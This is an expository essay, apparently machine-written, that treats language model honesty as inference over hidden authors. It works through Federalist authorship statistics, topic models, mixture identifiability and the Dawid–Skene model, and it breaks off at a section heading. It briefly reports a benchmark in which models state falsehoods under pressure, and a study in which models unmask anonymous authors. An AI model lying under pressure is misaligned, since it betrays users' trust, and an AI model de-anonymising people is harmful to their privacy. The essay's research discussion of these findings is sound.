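# Latent author variables in generative text models as a theory of language model honesty

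## Hidden authors in statistical models of text, and the claim about honesty

A latent author model is a statistical model that treats the words of a document as the product of an unobserved source, such as a person, newspaper, website or committee. Statisticians used such models in the 1960s to settle arguments over authorship, and computer scientists later used them to sort large collections of documents. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in text written by a very large number of people. According to the theory, a language model infers what kind of source produced the text it is given and continues the text as that source would, whether the source is a careful writer or a crank. How often the model tells the truth would then depend partly on the kind of source it infers.

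### Drawing a source, then a text

A generative model describes, in probabilities, how data are produced. The simplest one with a hidden author draws a source $s$ from some population with probability $p(s)$, then draws the text $x$ from that source's distribution over texts, $p(x\mid s)$. The reader sees $x$ but not $s$. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity that shapes the data a latent variable, and a model can have several. For each word, the model in *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues, 2004) draws one of the document's authors, then a topic from that author's interests, then the word from that topic.

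Bayes' rule runs the recipe backwards. The probability of a source before reading is the prior, $p(s)$. The probability after reading is the posterior, $p(s\mid x)$, which is proportional to $p(s)\,p(x\mid s)$. With two candidate sources, $H$ and $M$, dividing one posterior by the other cancels the constant:

$$\frac{p(H\mid x)}{p(M\mid x)}=\frac{p(H)}{p(M)}\times\frac{p(x\mid H)}{p(x\mid M)}$$

So the odds after reading are the odds before, times the ratio of how well each source predicted the text. Now take logarithms, and suppose that each source picks its words independently of one another:

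$$\log\frac{p(H\mid x)}{p(M\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(H)}{p(M)}+\sum_i\log\frac{p(x_i\mid H)}{p(x_i\mid M)}$$

Each word adds a positive or negative term to the total log odds. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means even odds, and 2.94 nats means odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. Real words are not independent, so adding their terms as if they were counts some of the evidence twice.

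Claims add up in the same way. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another is right half the time, and the reader can check each claim. A true claim adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats, in favour of the better source, and a false one takes away 1.61. If the better source is in fact speaking, the average comes to 0.37 nats per claim, so about eight claims are enough for 19 to 1. (A reader who can't check the claims has a much harder problem.)

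That average has a name, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of $H$ from $M$:

$$D(H\,\|\,M)=\sum_x p(x\mid H)\log\frac{p(x\mid H)}{p(x\mid M)}$$

The average evidence per claim is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sources produce the same distribution. It also depends on which source is making the claims. If it is the source that is right half the time, the evidence averages 0.51 nats per claim, and about six claims are enough.

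### The *Federalist* papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* essays anonymously, to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Most of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers have a generally agreed author, but 12 were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. Mosteller and Wallace (1963) used the dispute to test Bayesian methods on real data in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, and followed it with a full-length book in 1964.

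Hamilton and Madison are hard to tell apart by their writing. An earlier count found that Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Words tied to a topic are also risky markers, since any writer uses *war* more often in an essay about armies. Mosteller and Wallace therefore relied mostly on filler words. The best single marker they found was *upon*, which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

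Counts of a rare word roughly follow the Poisson distribution. For $x$ occurrences in $w$ thousand words, with rates $\mu_H$ and $\mu_M$ per thousand, the evidence for Hamilton is

$$x\ln\frac{\mu_H}{\mu_M}-w(\mu_H-\mu_M)=2.89\,x-2.83\,w$$

Each *upon* adds 2.89 nats to the log odds for Hamilton, and each thousand words of text subtracts 2.83. Hamilton's prose uses the word three times per thousand, for an average net gain of 5.84 nats per thousand words, so starting from even odds it takes about 500 words to reach 19 to 1. Madison's prose shifts the log odds in his favour by only 2.35 nats per thousand words, so reaching the same odds for him takes about 1,250 words. The shift is smaller because most of the evidence for Madison is the absence of a word that was rare anyway.

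Those are averages, and passages of this length vary a lot by chance. Under the same Poisson model, 22% of 500-word passages by Hamilton contain no *upon*, and a reader with no other evidence would favour Madison by about 4 to 1. Only 44% contain two or more, the number needed to pass 19 to 1 for Hamilton.

The real analysis used 30 words. Under one of its choices of prior, the evidence for Madison ran from 5.8 nats on No. 55 to 21.9 on No. 51, and all 12 essays favored him. Restoring a single *upon* that a later edition had dropped from No. 58 moved the log-odds by 2.8. The choice of prior had little effect, but the results depended heavily on the choice of word-count distribution. Under the plain Poisson, which does not let an author's habits vary from essay to essay, the figure for No. 51 rises to 33.4. Mosteller and Wallace suggested reducing the log-odds by about 9% for correlated words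 and 15% for an approximation in their estimates, and settled on 80 to 1 for No. 55, the weakest case. They thought even thousands to one might be a bit extreme after allowing for what they called "outrageous events", such as a blunder in the calculation.

*The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* reports strong evidence that Hamilton and Madison both had a hand in the 12 papers. If that is right, a model that assumes one author per text is wrong here. Its odds compare two wrong answers, Hamilton alone and Madison alone, and counting more words would not fix this.

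### Why predicting the next word involves the source

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Training adjusts the network to put more probability on the word that actually came next, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it too comes in nats. Authors appear nowhere in this objective. They matter anyway. If texts come from different sources, the best possible prediction is

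$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_s p(s\mid x_{1:n})\,p(x_{n+1}\mid s,x_{1:n})$$

which is each source's own prediction, weighted by the posterior probability that this source is the one writing.

The *Federalist* rates show how much a predictor can gain by inferring the author. On a 2,000-word essay by Madison, a predictor that always uses the two men's average rate for *upon* has a log loss about 2.1 nats higher than one given the author's identity. That excess comes from a single word and grows with the length of the essay. A predictor that starts from even odds and updates by Bayes' rule has an excess loss of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the whole essay and the whole vocabulary, because its mixture always gives the text at least half the probability that the true author's distribution does.

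That argument applies to the best possible predictor, which a trained network may not be. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with topics as the hidden quantity. They generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each from a model with five topics, and trained a small transformer (the type of network in most current language models) to predict the next word. Then they fitted a probe, a simple linear readout, to the network's internal activity. The probe identified the main topic 83% of the time in the easiest setting and 71% in the hardest, compared with 87% and 80% for the classical topic model. Unlike in real text, word order carried no information in these documents, but Zhang and colleagues also found similar topic information in three models trained on ordinary prose.

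### Language models as models of agents

The move from topics to people is due largely to Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Andreas claims that language models, when predicting words, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations cause what the model writes next, as an author's own intentions would.

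Andreas's demonstration uses an incoherent encyclopedia, in which each article has one author and lists ten things that author believes. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design that reads one token at a time) on 10,000 articles without author labels. The articles it generated were split almost evenly between the three author types. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type 98% of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type.

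An accuracy of 98% appears to be close to the best possible. If the two belief sets are equally large and share nothing, and each token is one proposition, then an A-type author is twice as likely to state a given proposition from A as an author who believes everything. Each such proposition therefore adds 0.69 nats of evidence for an A-type author, and five in a row favor that author by 32 to 1. An ideal reader would err only when an author who believes everything happened to state five propositions from the same side, and would be right 97.9% of the time.

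Andreas describes a similar process for real text, in which an agent with beliefs and desires is drawn from a population, forms an intention to communicate, and produces words from that intention. The evidence here is patchier. The case nearest to the claim about honesty comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. Models of the GPT-3 period gave truthful answers about 38% of the time under a plain prompt. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, which still left 42% of the answers wrong. After a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the questions. But the professor's prompt also described the goal of answering truthfully, so following an instruction would explain the gain about as well as inferring an author would.

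Andreas acknowledges several limits. The experiments show only narrow aspects of belief and intention, all in English, and the networks get these wrong often enough to contradict themselves within a paragraph. Some training text has no communicative purpose or no human author. Learning a latent variable without labels is also hard, because training can settle on the wrong one, especially when several hidden structures fit the data equally well. This last problem seems the most serious for a theory of honesty, because more computing power would not fix it.

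### Truthfulness, accuracy and honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for what AI systems say, distinguishes three properties. A system is truthful if what it states is true, undeluded if what it believes is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and its beliefs are true. But a truthful system need not be honest or undeluded, since a liar with mistaken beliefs may well say something true.

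Tests of AI systems often confuse accuracy with honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures them separately. It first puts each model under pressure to say something false, then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish the model's belief. Accuracy compares the belief with the truth, and honesty compares the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

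The theory of hidden sources is in the first place a theory of truthfulness. Write $r_s$ for the reliability of source $s$, the probability that a claim it makes is true. If a model continues a text as its source would, the chance that the next claim is true is

$$\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,r_s$$

With the two sources from earlier, which are right 90% and 50% of the time, that chance is 70% at even odds and 88% once the text has made the better source 19 times as likely as the other. The calculation doesn't include what either source believes. If one person sincerely holds a false view and another knows better but writes exactly the same things, the KL divergence between their distributions of text is zero, and we can't tell them apart from any amount of their text.

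In Andreas's view, a language model that has learned from people who disagree has no belief of its own about a disputed proposition, and only the particular agents it is modelling have beliefs. When a model faithfully continues the text of a sincere but mistaken author, it produces a false statement, but it is hard to identify anyone who has been dishonest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a related point about measurement, that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. To explain honesty as well as truthfulness, the theory needs a reasonably stable speaker, some way to find out what that speaker believes, and evidence that its statements follow those beliefs. It would also help if truthful sources resembled one another enough for a network to treat them as a group, which needs to be tested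 experimentally.

### Learning the sources and recognising one

Mosteller and Wallace took two steps that are easy to confuse. They first learned how Hamilton and Madison each wrote, from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. They then inferred which of the two wrote a disputed essay of a couple of thousand words.

Current language models are very good at the second job when the first has gone well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. On Reddit comments, its success rate was 2% for users with no activity in the same forum over the past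 year and 69% for those with more than 500 posts there. It also did better on longer stories, identifying who wrote 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

The prior also matters. If 3,672 people are equally likely to have written a review, the log-odds against any one of them start at 8.2 nats, compared with zero for Hamilton against Madison. Without a list, there are even more candidates. When Desai and colleagues supplied the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It could not have exceeded 84%, because some reviewers were not on the list.

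The same work gives some support to Andreas's second claim, that what a model infers about an author also drives what it writes. Desai and colleagues asked another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, to imitate Reddit users from the username and forum alone, and then to name the author of each imitation. It named the intended user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both rated familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it had neither rated familiar nor identified. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, a human reader might not have seen the likeness. All of these tests also concern identifying an author, which is different from judging how far to trust one.

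Mosteller and Wallace had essays of known authorship to learn from. A language model's training text has some bylines, a great deal of unsigned prose, and no list of the kinds of source it contains, so the model has to learn the kinds from the same text in which it must recognise them. In 1963 Mosteller and Wallace listed a version of this problem, dividing a collection of essays into groups by similar authors, among those still open to original ideas.

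## The author-topic model: how much text identifies the groups behind a corpus

The author-topic model takes the names on each document as given, which makes the problem that Mosteller and Wallace left open much easier. It estimates what each person writes about and which co-author supplied which words. A later model adds a layer of hidden author groups. Without bylines, a model has to infer the groups from the text alone. It is then a mathematical question how many documents are needed, and how long they must be, for only one set of groups to fit them.

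### Author, topic, word

Rosen-Zvi and colleagues combined two simpler models. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each document mixes the topics in its own proportions. In the simple author model, each author has a single distribution over words and there are no topics. The author-topic model, which draws an author, then a topic, then a word, gives the topic proportions to authors instead of documents. Each of a document's $A_d$ listed authors is equally likely to supply any given word, so the probability that the word is $w$ is

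$$\frac{1}{A_d}\sum_{a}\sum_{j}\theta_{aj}\,\phi_{jw}$$

where $a$ runs over the listed authors, $\theta_{aj}$ is the share of topic $j$ in author $a$'s writing, and $\phi_{jw}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $j$.

Rosen-Zvi and colleagues fitted the model to 1,740 papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, with 2,037 authors and 2.3 million words. They also fitted it to 162,489 abstracts from CiteSeer, an index of computer science papers, with 85,465 authors and 11.7 million words. Finding the exact best values of $\theta$ and $\phi$ is intractable at this size, so they used Gibbs sampling, which starts from a random guess and improves it one word at a time.

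The sampler begins by assigning every word to a random topic and to a random author from the document's list. Then it visits each word in turn, takes it out of the counts, and draws a new topic $j$ and author $a$ for it with probability proportional to

$$\frac{C_{wj}+\beta}{\sum_{w'}C_{w'j}+V\beta}\times\frac{C_{aj}+\alpha}{\sum_{j'}C_{aj'}+T\alpha}$$

Here $C_{wj}$ counts how often word $w$ currently has topic $j$, and $C_{aj}$ counts how many of author $a$'s words have that topic. $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the number of topics. The small constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep a count of zero from producing a probability of zero.

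Suppose two people wrote a paper together, and the sampler currently assigns 1,000 words to each. Of these, 400 of the first author's words and 10 of the second's are in a topic about kernel methods. With 100 topics, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the second fraction is 0.381 for the first author and 0.010 for the second. If the word *kernel* goes to that topic, the odds are 38 to 1 that it goes to the first author. That assignment raises the first author's count, and over many passes the topics and the authors' profiles both become more distinct. Two thousand passes over the NIPS papers took 12 hours on an ordinary PC, and Rosen-Zvi and colleagues ran the sampler from ten random starts.

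The profiles were fairly informative. For 102 single-author papers outside the training set, Rosen-Zvi and colleagues ranked all 2,037 authors by how well each one's profile predicted the text. With 400 topics, the true author ranked in the top 20 on average. Knowing the author also helped predict a paper's words when little of the paper was available to the model. When more was available, plain LDA did better because it could adapt to the paper without being tied to its authors' earlier writing.

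These profiles describe interests more than style. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues removed extremely common words before fitting the model, as is standard for topic models. This probably discarded most of the filler words that Mosteller and Wallace had relied on.

### A layer of author groups

One of the 100 NIPS topics was closer to a research group than to a subject. Its leading words included *Hinton*, *Dayan* and *university*, and its top authors were mostly Geoffrey Hinton and his former students and postdocs. The author-topic model has no variable for groups, so it could only represent this one as a topic.

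*Clust-LDA* (Ning, Qu and colleagues, 2018) added such a variable for targeted marketing on social media, where most users write too little for anyone to estimate their individual profiles. In the model, each author belongs to one hidden group with a typical mix of topics. Each document's mix varies around that of its author's group, and the model generates words from the topics as before. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning authors to groups given the topics and estimating topics given the groups.

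On simulated data with 489 authors, 852 documents of about 20 words each and three groups, the procedure usually recovered the groups well. It scored above 0.9 on the Rand index, the share of pairs on which two groupings agree about whether the pair belongs together, as long as the groups had distinct interests and the noise was mild. It did less well on real data. Ning and colleagues pooled 6,997 comments by 1,662 Reddit users from forums about three television shows and set the number of groups to three in advance. The Rand index against the actual forums was 0.63, while random sorting into three equal groups would score about 0.56. One group captured 87% of the comments about *Evangelion*, a Japanese animated series with distinctive character names, but the model largely failed to separate two American comedies.

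Neither model has a variable for truth. Both treat a document as a bag of words and ignore word order, so two people who use the same vocabulary to make opposite claims about vaccines get the same profile. Clust-LDA groups people who write about similar things, regardless of whether their claims are true.

### Unsigned documents with one, two or three claims

To see what a corpus could reveal about reliability, suppose we remove the names and words and keep only a label for each claim, correctly marking it true or false. (The Dawid–Skene model deals with the case where nobody can label every claim correctly.) Suppose also that each document comes from one source, all sources in a group are equally reliable, and claims are independent given the group. The only clue to the groups is then that claims in the same document share a source.

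When each document makes only one claim, the corpus doesn't show how reliable each group of sources is. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half the sources are right 3/4 of the time and the other half are right 1/4 of the time. Their corpus looks the same as one in which half the sources are always right and half are always wrong, because half the claims are true in both cases.

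Two claims per document are still not enough. Compare these two populations:

- half the sources have reliability 0.9 and half have 0.5;
- 80% of the sources have reliability 0.8 and 20% have 0.3.

In both populations, 70% of claims are true. The chance that both claims in a document are true is $(0.81+0.25)/2=0.53$ in the first and $0.8\times0.64+0.2\times0.09=0.53$ in the second. So in both populations, exactly one claim is true in 34% of documents and neither is true in 13%. Even with a billion such documents, we could not tell whether half the sources are right 50% of the time or a fifth are right only 30% of the time.

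A third claim breaks the tie, though not by much:

| True claims out of three | Half at 0.9, half at 0.5 | 80% at 0.8, 20% at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| 0 | 6.3% | 7.5% |

The KL divergence between these two columns is about 0.007 nats per document. By comparison, it is 0.37 nats per claim for distinguishing a 90% reliable source from a 50% reliable one when both reliabilities are known.

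A likelihood test, which picks the population that the summed evidence favours, needs roughly 600 three-claim documents to be right about 92% of the time and about 800 to reach 95%. Most of the evidence comes from documents with one or two true claims. A test that used only the share of documents with all three claims true would need nearly 14,000 documents to reach 92%.

Estimating the reliabilities from scratch is even harder than this test, which only has to choose between two candidates. If the first population is the real one, estimating both reliabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 3,900 documents. About 260 would be enough if each document were labeled with its group.

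Making documents longer helps far more than adding more of them. When each document contains ten claims, the likelihood test reaches 92% with about 20 documents, or 200 claims in total instead of 1,800.

### The 2m − 1 theorem

The example is an instance of a general theorem. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved that any mixture of $m$ groups is identifiable if each document contains $2m-1$ observations, and that for every $m$ some mixtures are not identifiable with $2m-2$. A mixture is identifiable if no other mixture of $m$ or fewer groups produces the same distribution of documents. Two groups need three observations per document, and ten groups need 19. The theorem makes no assumption about the groups' distributions, and the observations can be words, measurements or anything else with more than one possible value.

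For true/false claims, the sufficient condition dates back to Henry Teicher in 1963. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to a language model's repeated yes-or-no judgments of the same item. With two hidden classes, the condition requires at least three judgments per item.

The proof for true/false claims uses moments. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the sources and has reliability $r_g$, the $i$-th moment is

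$$\mu_i=\sum_g w_g\,r_g^{\,i}$$

which is the probability that $i$ claims from one document are all true. Documents with $n$ claims reveal the moments up to $\mu_n$ and nothing else about the groups. There are $m$ unknown reliabilities and $m-1$ unknown shares (the last share is whatever is left over), so $2m-1$ moments give as many equations as unknowns.

To see that this is enough, suppose that two mixtures of at most $m$ groups agree on every moment up to $\mu_{2m-1}$. List all the reliabilities that occur in either one. There are at most $2m$ of them. For each reliability $x$ on the list, let $d_x$ be its share in the first mixture minus its share in the second. Because the moments agree,

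$$\sum_x d_x\,q(x)=0$$

for every polynomial $q$ of degree up to $2m-1$. Now choose a $q$ that is zero at every reliability on the list except one. Such a polynomial needs a degree of at most $2m-1$, so it is allowed. The sum shrinks to a single term, and that reliability's $d_x$ must be zero. The same argument works for each reliability on the list, so the two mixtures are identical.

With one moment fewer, the polynomial needed in the last step can be one degree too high. The equations then have nonzero solutions, and the signs of the differences alternate along the scale. In the example, the differences at 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 are −0.2, +0.5, −0.8 and +0.5. For any four different reliabilities, some mixture of the lowest and third-lowest is indistinguishable from some mixture of the other two in documents with two claims.

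The moments also provide a way to calculate the reliabilities. Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues (2020), in *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models*, analysed a method that Gaspard de Prony published in 1795, in which the reliabilities are the roots of a polynomial. For two groups it is $x^2-sx+p$, with

$$\mu_2-s\mu_1+p=0,\qquad \mu_3-s\mu_2+p\mu_1=0$$

Moments of 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427 give $x^2-1.4x+0.45$, whose roots are 0.9 and 0.5. If the third moment is 0.415 instead, the polynomial becomes $x^2-1.1x+0.24$, whose roots are 0.8 and 0.3. This change of 0.012 in one frequency lowers one group's reliability by 0.1 and the other's by 0.2.

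### How many groups, and whether they are groups at all

The theorem rules out other mixtures with the same number of groups or fewer, but not mixtures with more. Suppose that 27% of sources are always right, 71% are right 61% of the time, and 2% are always wrong. Three-claim documents from these sources match the first column of the table above to within rounding. So a reader who doesn't know the number of groups can't tell whether the corpus contains a group that is always right. A fourth claim would distinguish the two mixtures, since all four claims are true in 35.9% of documents from the original two groups and 36.5% of documents from these three. In general, checking that there are only $m$ groups takes $2m$ claims per document.

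Identifying the groups also depends heavily on the assumption that all members of a group are equally reliable. Suppose that a corpus comes from a single group whose members' reliabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It could equally be described as coming from two groups of equal size, one with density $2r$ at reliability $r$ and the other with density $2(1-r)$. The first group's average reliability is two thirds and the second's is one third, so it is natural to call them the reliable and unreliable groups. But their densities average to 1 at every $r$, the same as the single group's density, so no amount of text, in documents of any length, can distinguish the two descriptions.

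*On the identifiability of Dirichlet mixture models* (2026) proves that this kind of splitting is possible in mixtures of Dirichlet distributions, which generalize the densities just used to more than two outcomes. The problem carries over to LDA even when the topics are known. This seems to me a more basic obstacle for a theory of source groups than short documents are, because the number of groups may depend on the analyst's choice of model when reliability varies smoothly across sources.

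Even when a model is identifiable in principle, realistic samples can be too small to identify it. Dharmawan and Chin (2026), in *When Is Membership Graded?*, studied whether data can show that each unit is a blend of two types rather than a member of one. In their model, where each observation is a single number, unlimited data can show this. But they proved that no test can keep the sum of its two error rates below one half with fewer than about 2,600 observations in one setting and 77,000 in another. They also simulated 100 datasets in which every unit was a blend. In all 100, a Bayesian analysis using the correct model and the default priors of published software wrongly indicated that each unit belonged to a single type.

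### The number of documents

The theorem assumes unlimited documents. Rabani, Schulman and Swamy (2012), in *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains*, proved that for some mixtures the number of documents needed grows exponentially with the number of groups, even if documents are longer than the minimum by any constant factor. Their proof uses two mixtures whose reliabilities alternate at even intervals along the scale, with shares chosen so that the two mixtures' moments are equal up to $\mu_{2m-2}$ and the next moments are nearly equal.

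The number of documents needed grows quickly even when there are few groups. Suppose the alternating reliabilities are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, which makes the sources as different as the scale allows. With two groups, for example, one mixture has reliabilities of 0 and 2/3 and the other has 1/3 and 1. If each document has the minimum $2m-1$ claims, a likelihood test that is right about 92% of the time needs about 30 documents for two groups, 1,150 for three, and 46,000 for four.

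When groups lie closer together, identifying them takes more documents. Gordon and colleagues showed in 2023 that around $(1/\zeta)^{O(m)}$ documents are enough, where $\zeta$ is the smallest gap between groups and the exponent $O(m)$ grows in proportion to $m$. They also proved that nearly as many are necessary.

Much longer documents remove the problem. Rabani and colleagues calculated that with gaps of around $1/m$ between reliabilities and on the order of $m^2\log m$ claims per document, a number of documents proportional to $m^3$ is enough. Each document is then long enough to show its source's reliability directly, without using moments to separate the sources. For a corpus in which most documents are posts of a few sentences, the exponential bound is the relevant one, at least if truth values are the only evidence.

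### Why words need fewer observations than truth values

Words are better evidence than truth values of which group wrote a text, because there are more words to choose from. A distribution over true and false has one free parameter, the reliability, while a distribution over a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 9,999, so groups can differ in unrelated ways.

Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, made this exact. Distributions are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. If every set of $k$ groups has linearly independent distributions, then the mixture is identifiable with

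$$n\ge\frac{2m-1}{k-1}$$

observations per document, and in general no smaller number will do. Any two different distributions are independent, so $k$ is at least 2, which gives back $2m-1$. If all $m$ groups are independent, the right-hand side is $2+1/(m-1)$, and three observations are enough for any number of groups.

For 100 groups, true/false claims require 199 observations per document. Every true/false distribution is a weighted sum of any other two, so $k$ can never exceed 2 and the requirement stays at 199. If an analyst sorts the vocabulary into ten clusters and records only each word's cluster, $k$ can be as high as 10, in which case 23 words are enough. With the full vocabulary, three words are enough if the groups' word distributions are linearly independent. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher also show that distributions chosen at random are linearly independent with probability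 one, provided the vocabulary has at least as many words as there are groups.

In practice, even fewer words may be enough. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) calls the $2m-1$ bound "probably pessimistic" and fits topics to pairs of words from tweets. Two words are enough if, for instance, each group sometimes uses a word that no other group uses.

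Three words per document are enough to identify the groups behind a large corpus, but not to tell which group wrote a particular document. The words must be drawn independently given the group, and neighbouring words in a sentence are not.

How far the requirement falls depends on how the groups differ. Suppose sources vary only in how far they mix two styles, such as cautious and sensational. Their word distributions then all lie on a line between two extremes, so any three are linearly dependent and the requirement returns to $2m-1$. Rabani and colleagues use this case to show where faster algorithms fail. If reliability shows up in text only as a position on one such scale, a large vocabulary doesn't lower the requirement below what it would be with only truth values.

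### Kruskal's condition

The result for three observations comes from a theorem about three-way tables that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, used it to settle a range of identification problems. Take three observations that are independent given the group, and let $I_1$ be the largest number such that every set of $I_1$ groups has linearly independent distributions for the first observation. Define $I_2$ and $I_3$ in the same way for the other two. The mixture is identifiable if

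$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2m+2$$

With three words from the same distribution, this becomes $3k\ge2m+2$, which agrees with the bound of Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher. The three observations can also differ in kind, and each can combine several smaller ones.

Bundling requires far fewer claims when the claims are answers to a fixed list of questions. So far the claims have been interchangeable, with one reliability per group. Allman and colleagues showed that if each group instead has its own chance of being right on each question, $2\lceil\log_2 m\rceil+1$ yes-or-no answers are enough to identify $m$ groups for all settings of the probabilities except a set of measure zero. For 100 groups, that is 15 answers instead of 199. The interchangeable claims of the earlier examples fall in the exceptional set, and settings close to it presumably need a great many documents.

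Counting equations can give the wrong answer, so it can't replace a theorem of this kind. With three groups and four yes-or-no questions, the table of answers has 15 free numbers to determine 14 unknowns. But Allman and colleagues cite a 1970s result by Leo Goodman that the tables such groups can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same table. Five questions are generically enough to identify the groups.

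Kruskal's condition also covers the case that matters most for a theory of honesty, in which a document contains both words and claims. Suppose each document has two words and one checked claim, the $m$ groups have linearly independent vocabularies, and no two groups are equally reliable. The three Kruskal ranks are then $m$, $m$ and 2, which sum to $2m+2$, the minimum the condition requires. Under these assumptions, one checked claim per document is enough to identify every group's reliability.

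Suppose two groups, careful reporters and fluent fabricators, each use every word as often as the other does. Vocabulary then can't help us tell them apart. For each of the two words, the number in Kruskal's condition drops from $m$ to 1, and the condition fails. If the corpus contains only these two groups, we again have only the true/false marks to distinguish them, and we need at least three checked claims per document to learn how reliable each group is.

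## The Dawid–Skene model: judging sources without an answer key

The calculations so far assumed that someone could mark each claim true or false. Nobody has done that for most claims in a large corpus, but different sources often answer the same question, and their agreements and disagreements are evidence of which sources are reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use this evidence for patient records, which contain measurement errors and often have no "true" entry to check against. Their model later became a standard tool in crowdsourcing, where companies pay many online workers to label the same images or texts.

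### One hidden answer and several hidden error rates

In the model, each question has a true answer that nobody observes. Each source has a table of the probabilities that it gives answer $h$ when the truth is $g$. Given the true answer, the sources err independently of one another. A simpler version for yes-or-no questions gives source $i$ a single reliability $p_i$, the same for every question. Gao and Zhou (2016) analysed this version in detail in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*.

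The Dawid–Skene model is a mixture model like those in the author-topic section, where the hidden group was a kind of source and the observations were its claims. Now the hidden group is the true answer, and the observations are what different sources say about it. With two possible answers, Kruskal's condition requires three ranks that add up to six, so three sources are enough as long as none of them is merely guessing.

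If we knew the reliabilities, we could work out the answers, and if we knew the answers, we could count each source's mistakes. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two. It starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each source's reliability as the average probability that its answers are right. Then it uses those reliabilities to update the odds on every question:

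$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\prod_{i\text{ says yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\times\prod_{i\text{ says no}}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Each vote adds $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ nats to the log-odds of the answer it supports, which is 2.20 for a source of reliability 0.9, 1.39 for 0.8 and 0.85 for 0.7. If the most reliable of these three sources votes yes and the other two vote no, the odds are 28 to 27 in favour of no. In the next round, the most reliable source gets credit for 27/55 of a correct answer on that question, and the other two get 28/55 each.

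The estimates EM reaches depend on where it starts, so it is less sure than Dawid and Skene suggested when they called it a "slow but sure" way to the best-fitting estimates. If every reliability starts at exactly one half, every answer stays at even odds and the estimates never change. Gao and Zhou point out that an estimate also stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1. Their version of the algorithm keeps all estimates slightly inside those limits and computes a good starting point first.

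An example in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) shows how much the starting point can matter, although the survey uses it for a different purpose. Three sources give the birthplaces of six American and Indian politicians. Sources 2 and 3 agree about Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and Source 1 contradicts them each time. Sources 1 and 2 say George Washington was born in Virginia, while Source 3 says Maryland. Sources 1 and 3 say Barack Obama was born in Kenya, while Source 2 says Hawaii. All three disagree about Gandhi. According to the survey, a method that estimates reliability can return Hawaii for Obama even though most of the sources say Kenya.

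But the pattern of agreement stays the same if Sources 2 and 3 are swapped. So a method that starts by assuming all three are equally reliable, and returns Virginia for Washington, must also return Kenya for Obama. To get both birthplaces right, it needs some other reason to favour Source 2. With a different starting point, it could just as easily rate Source 3 as infallible and return Maryland for Washington and Kenya for Obama.

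### Recovering reliability from agreement

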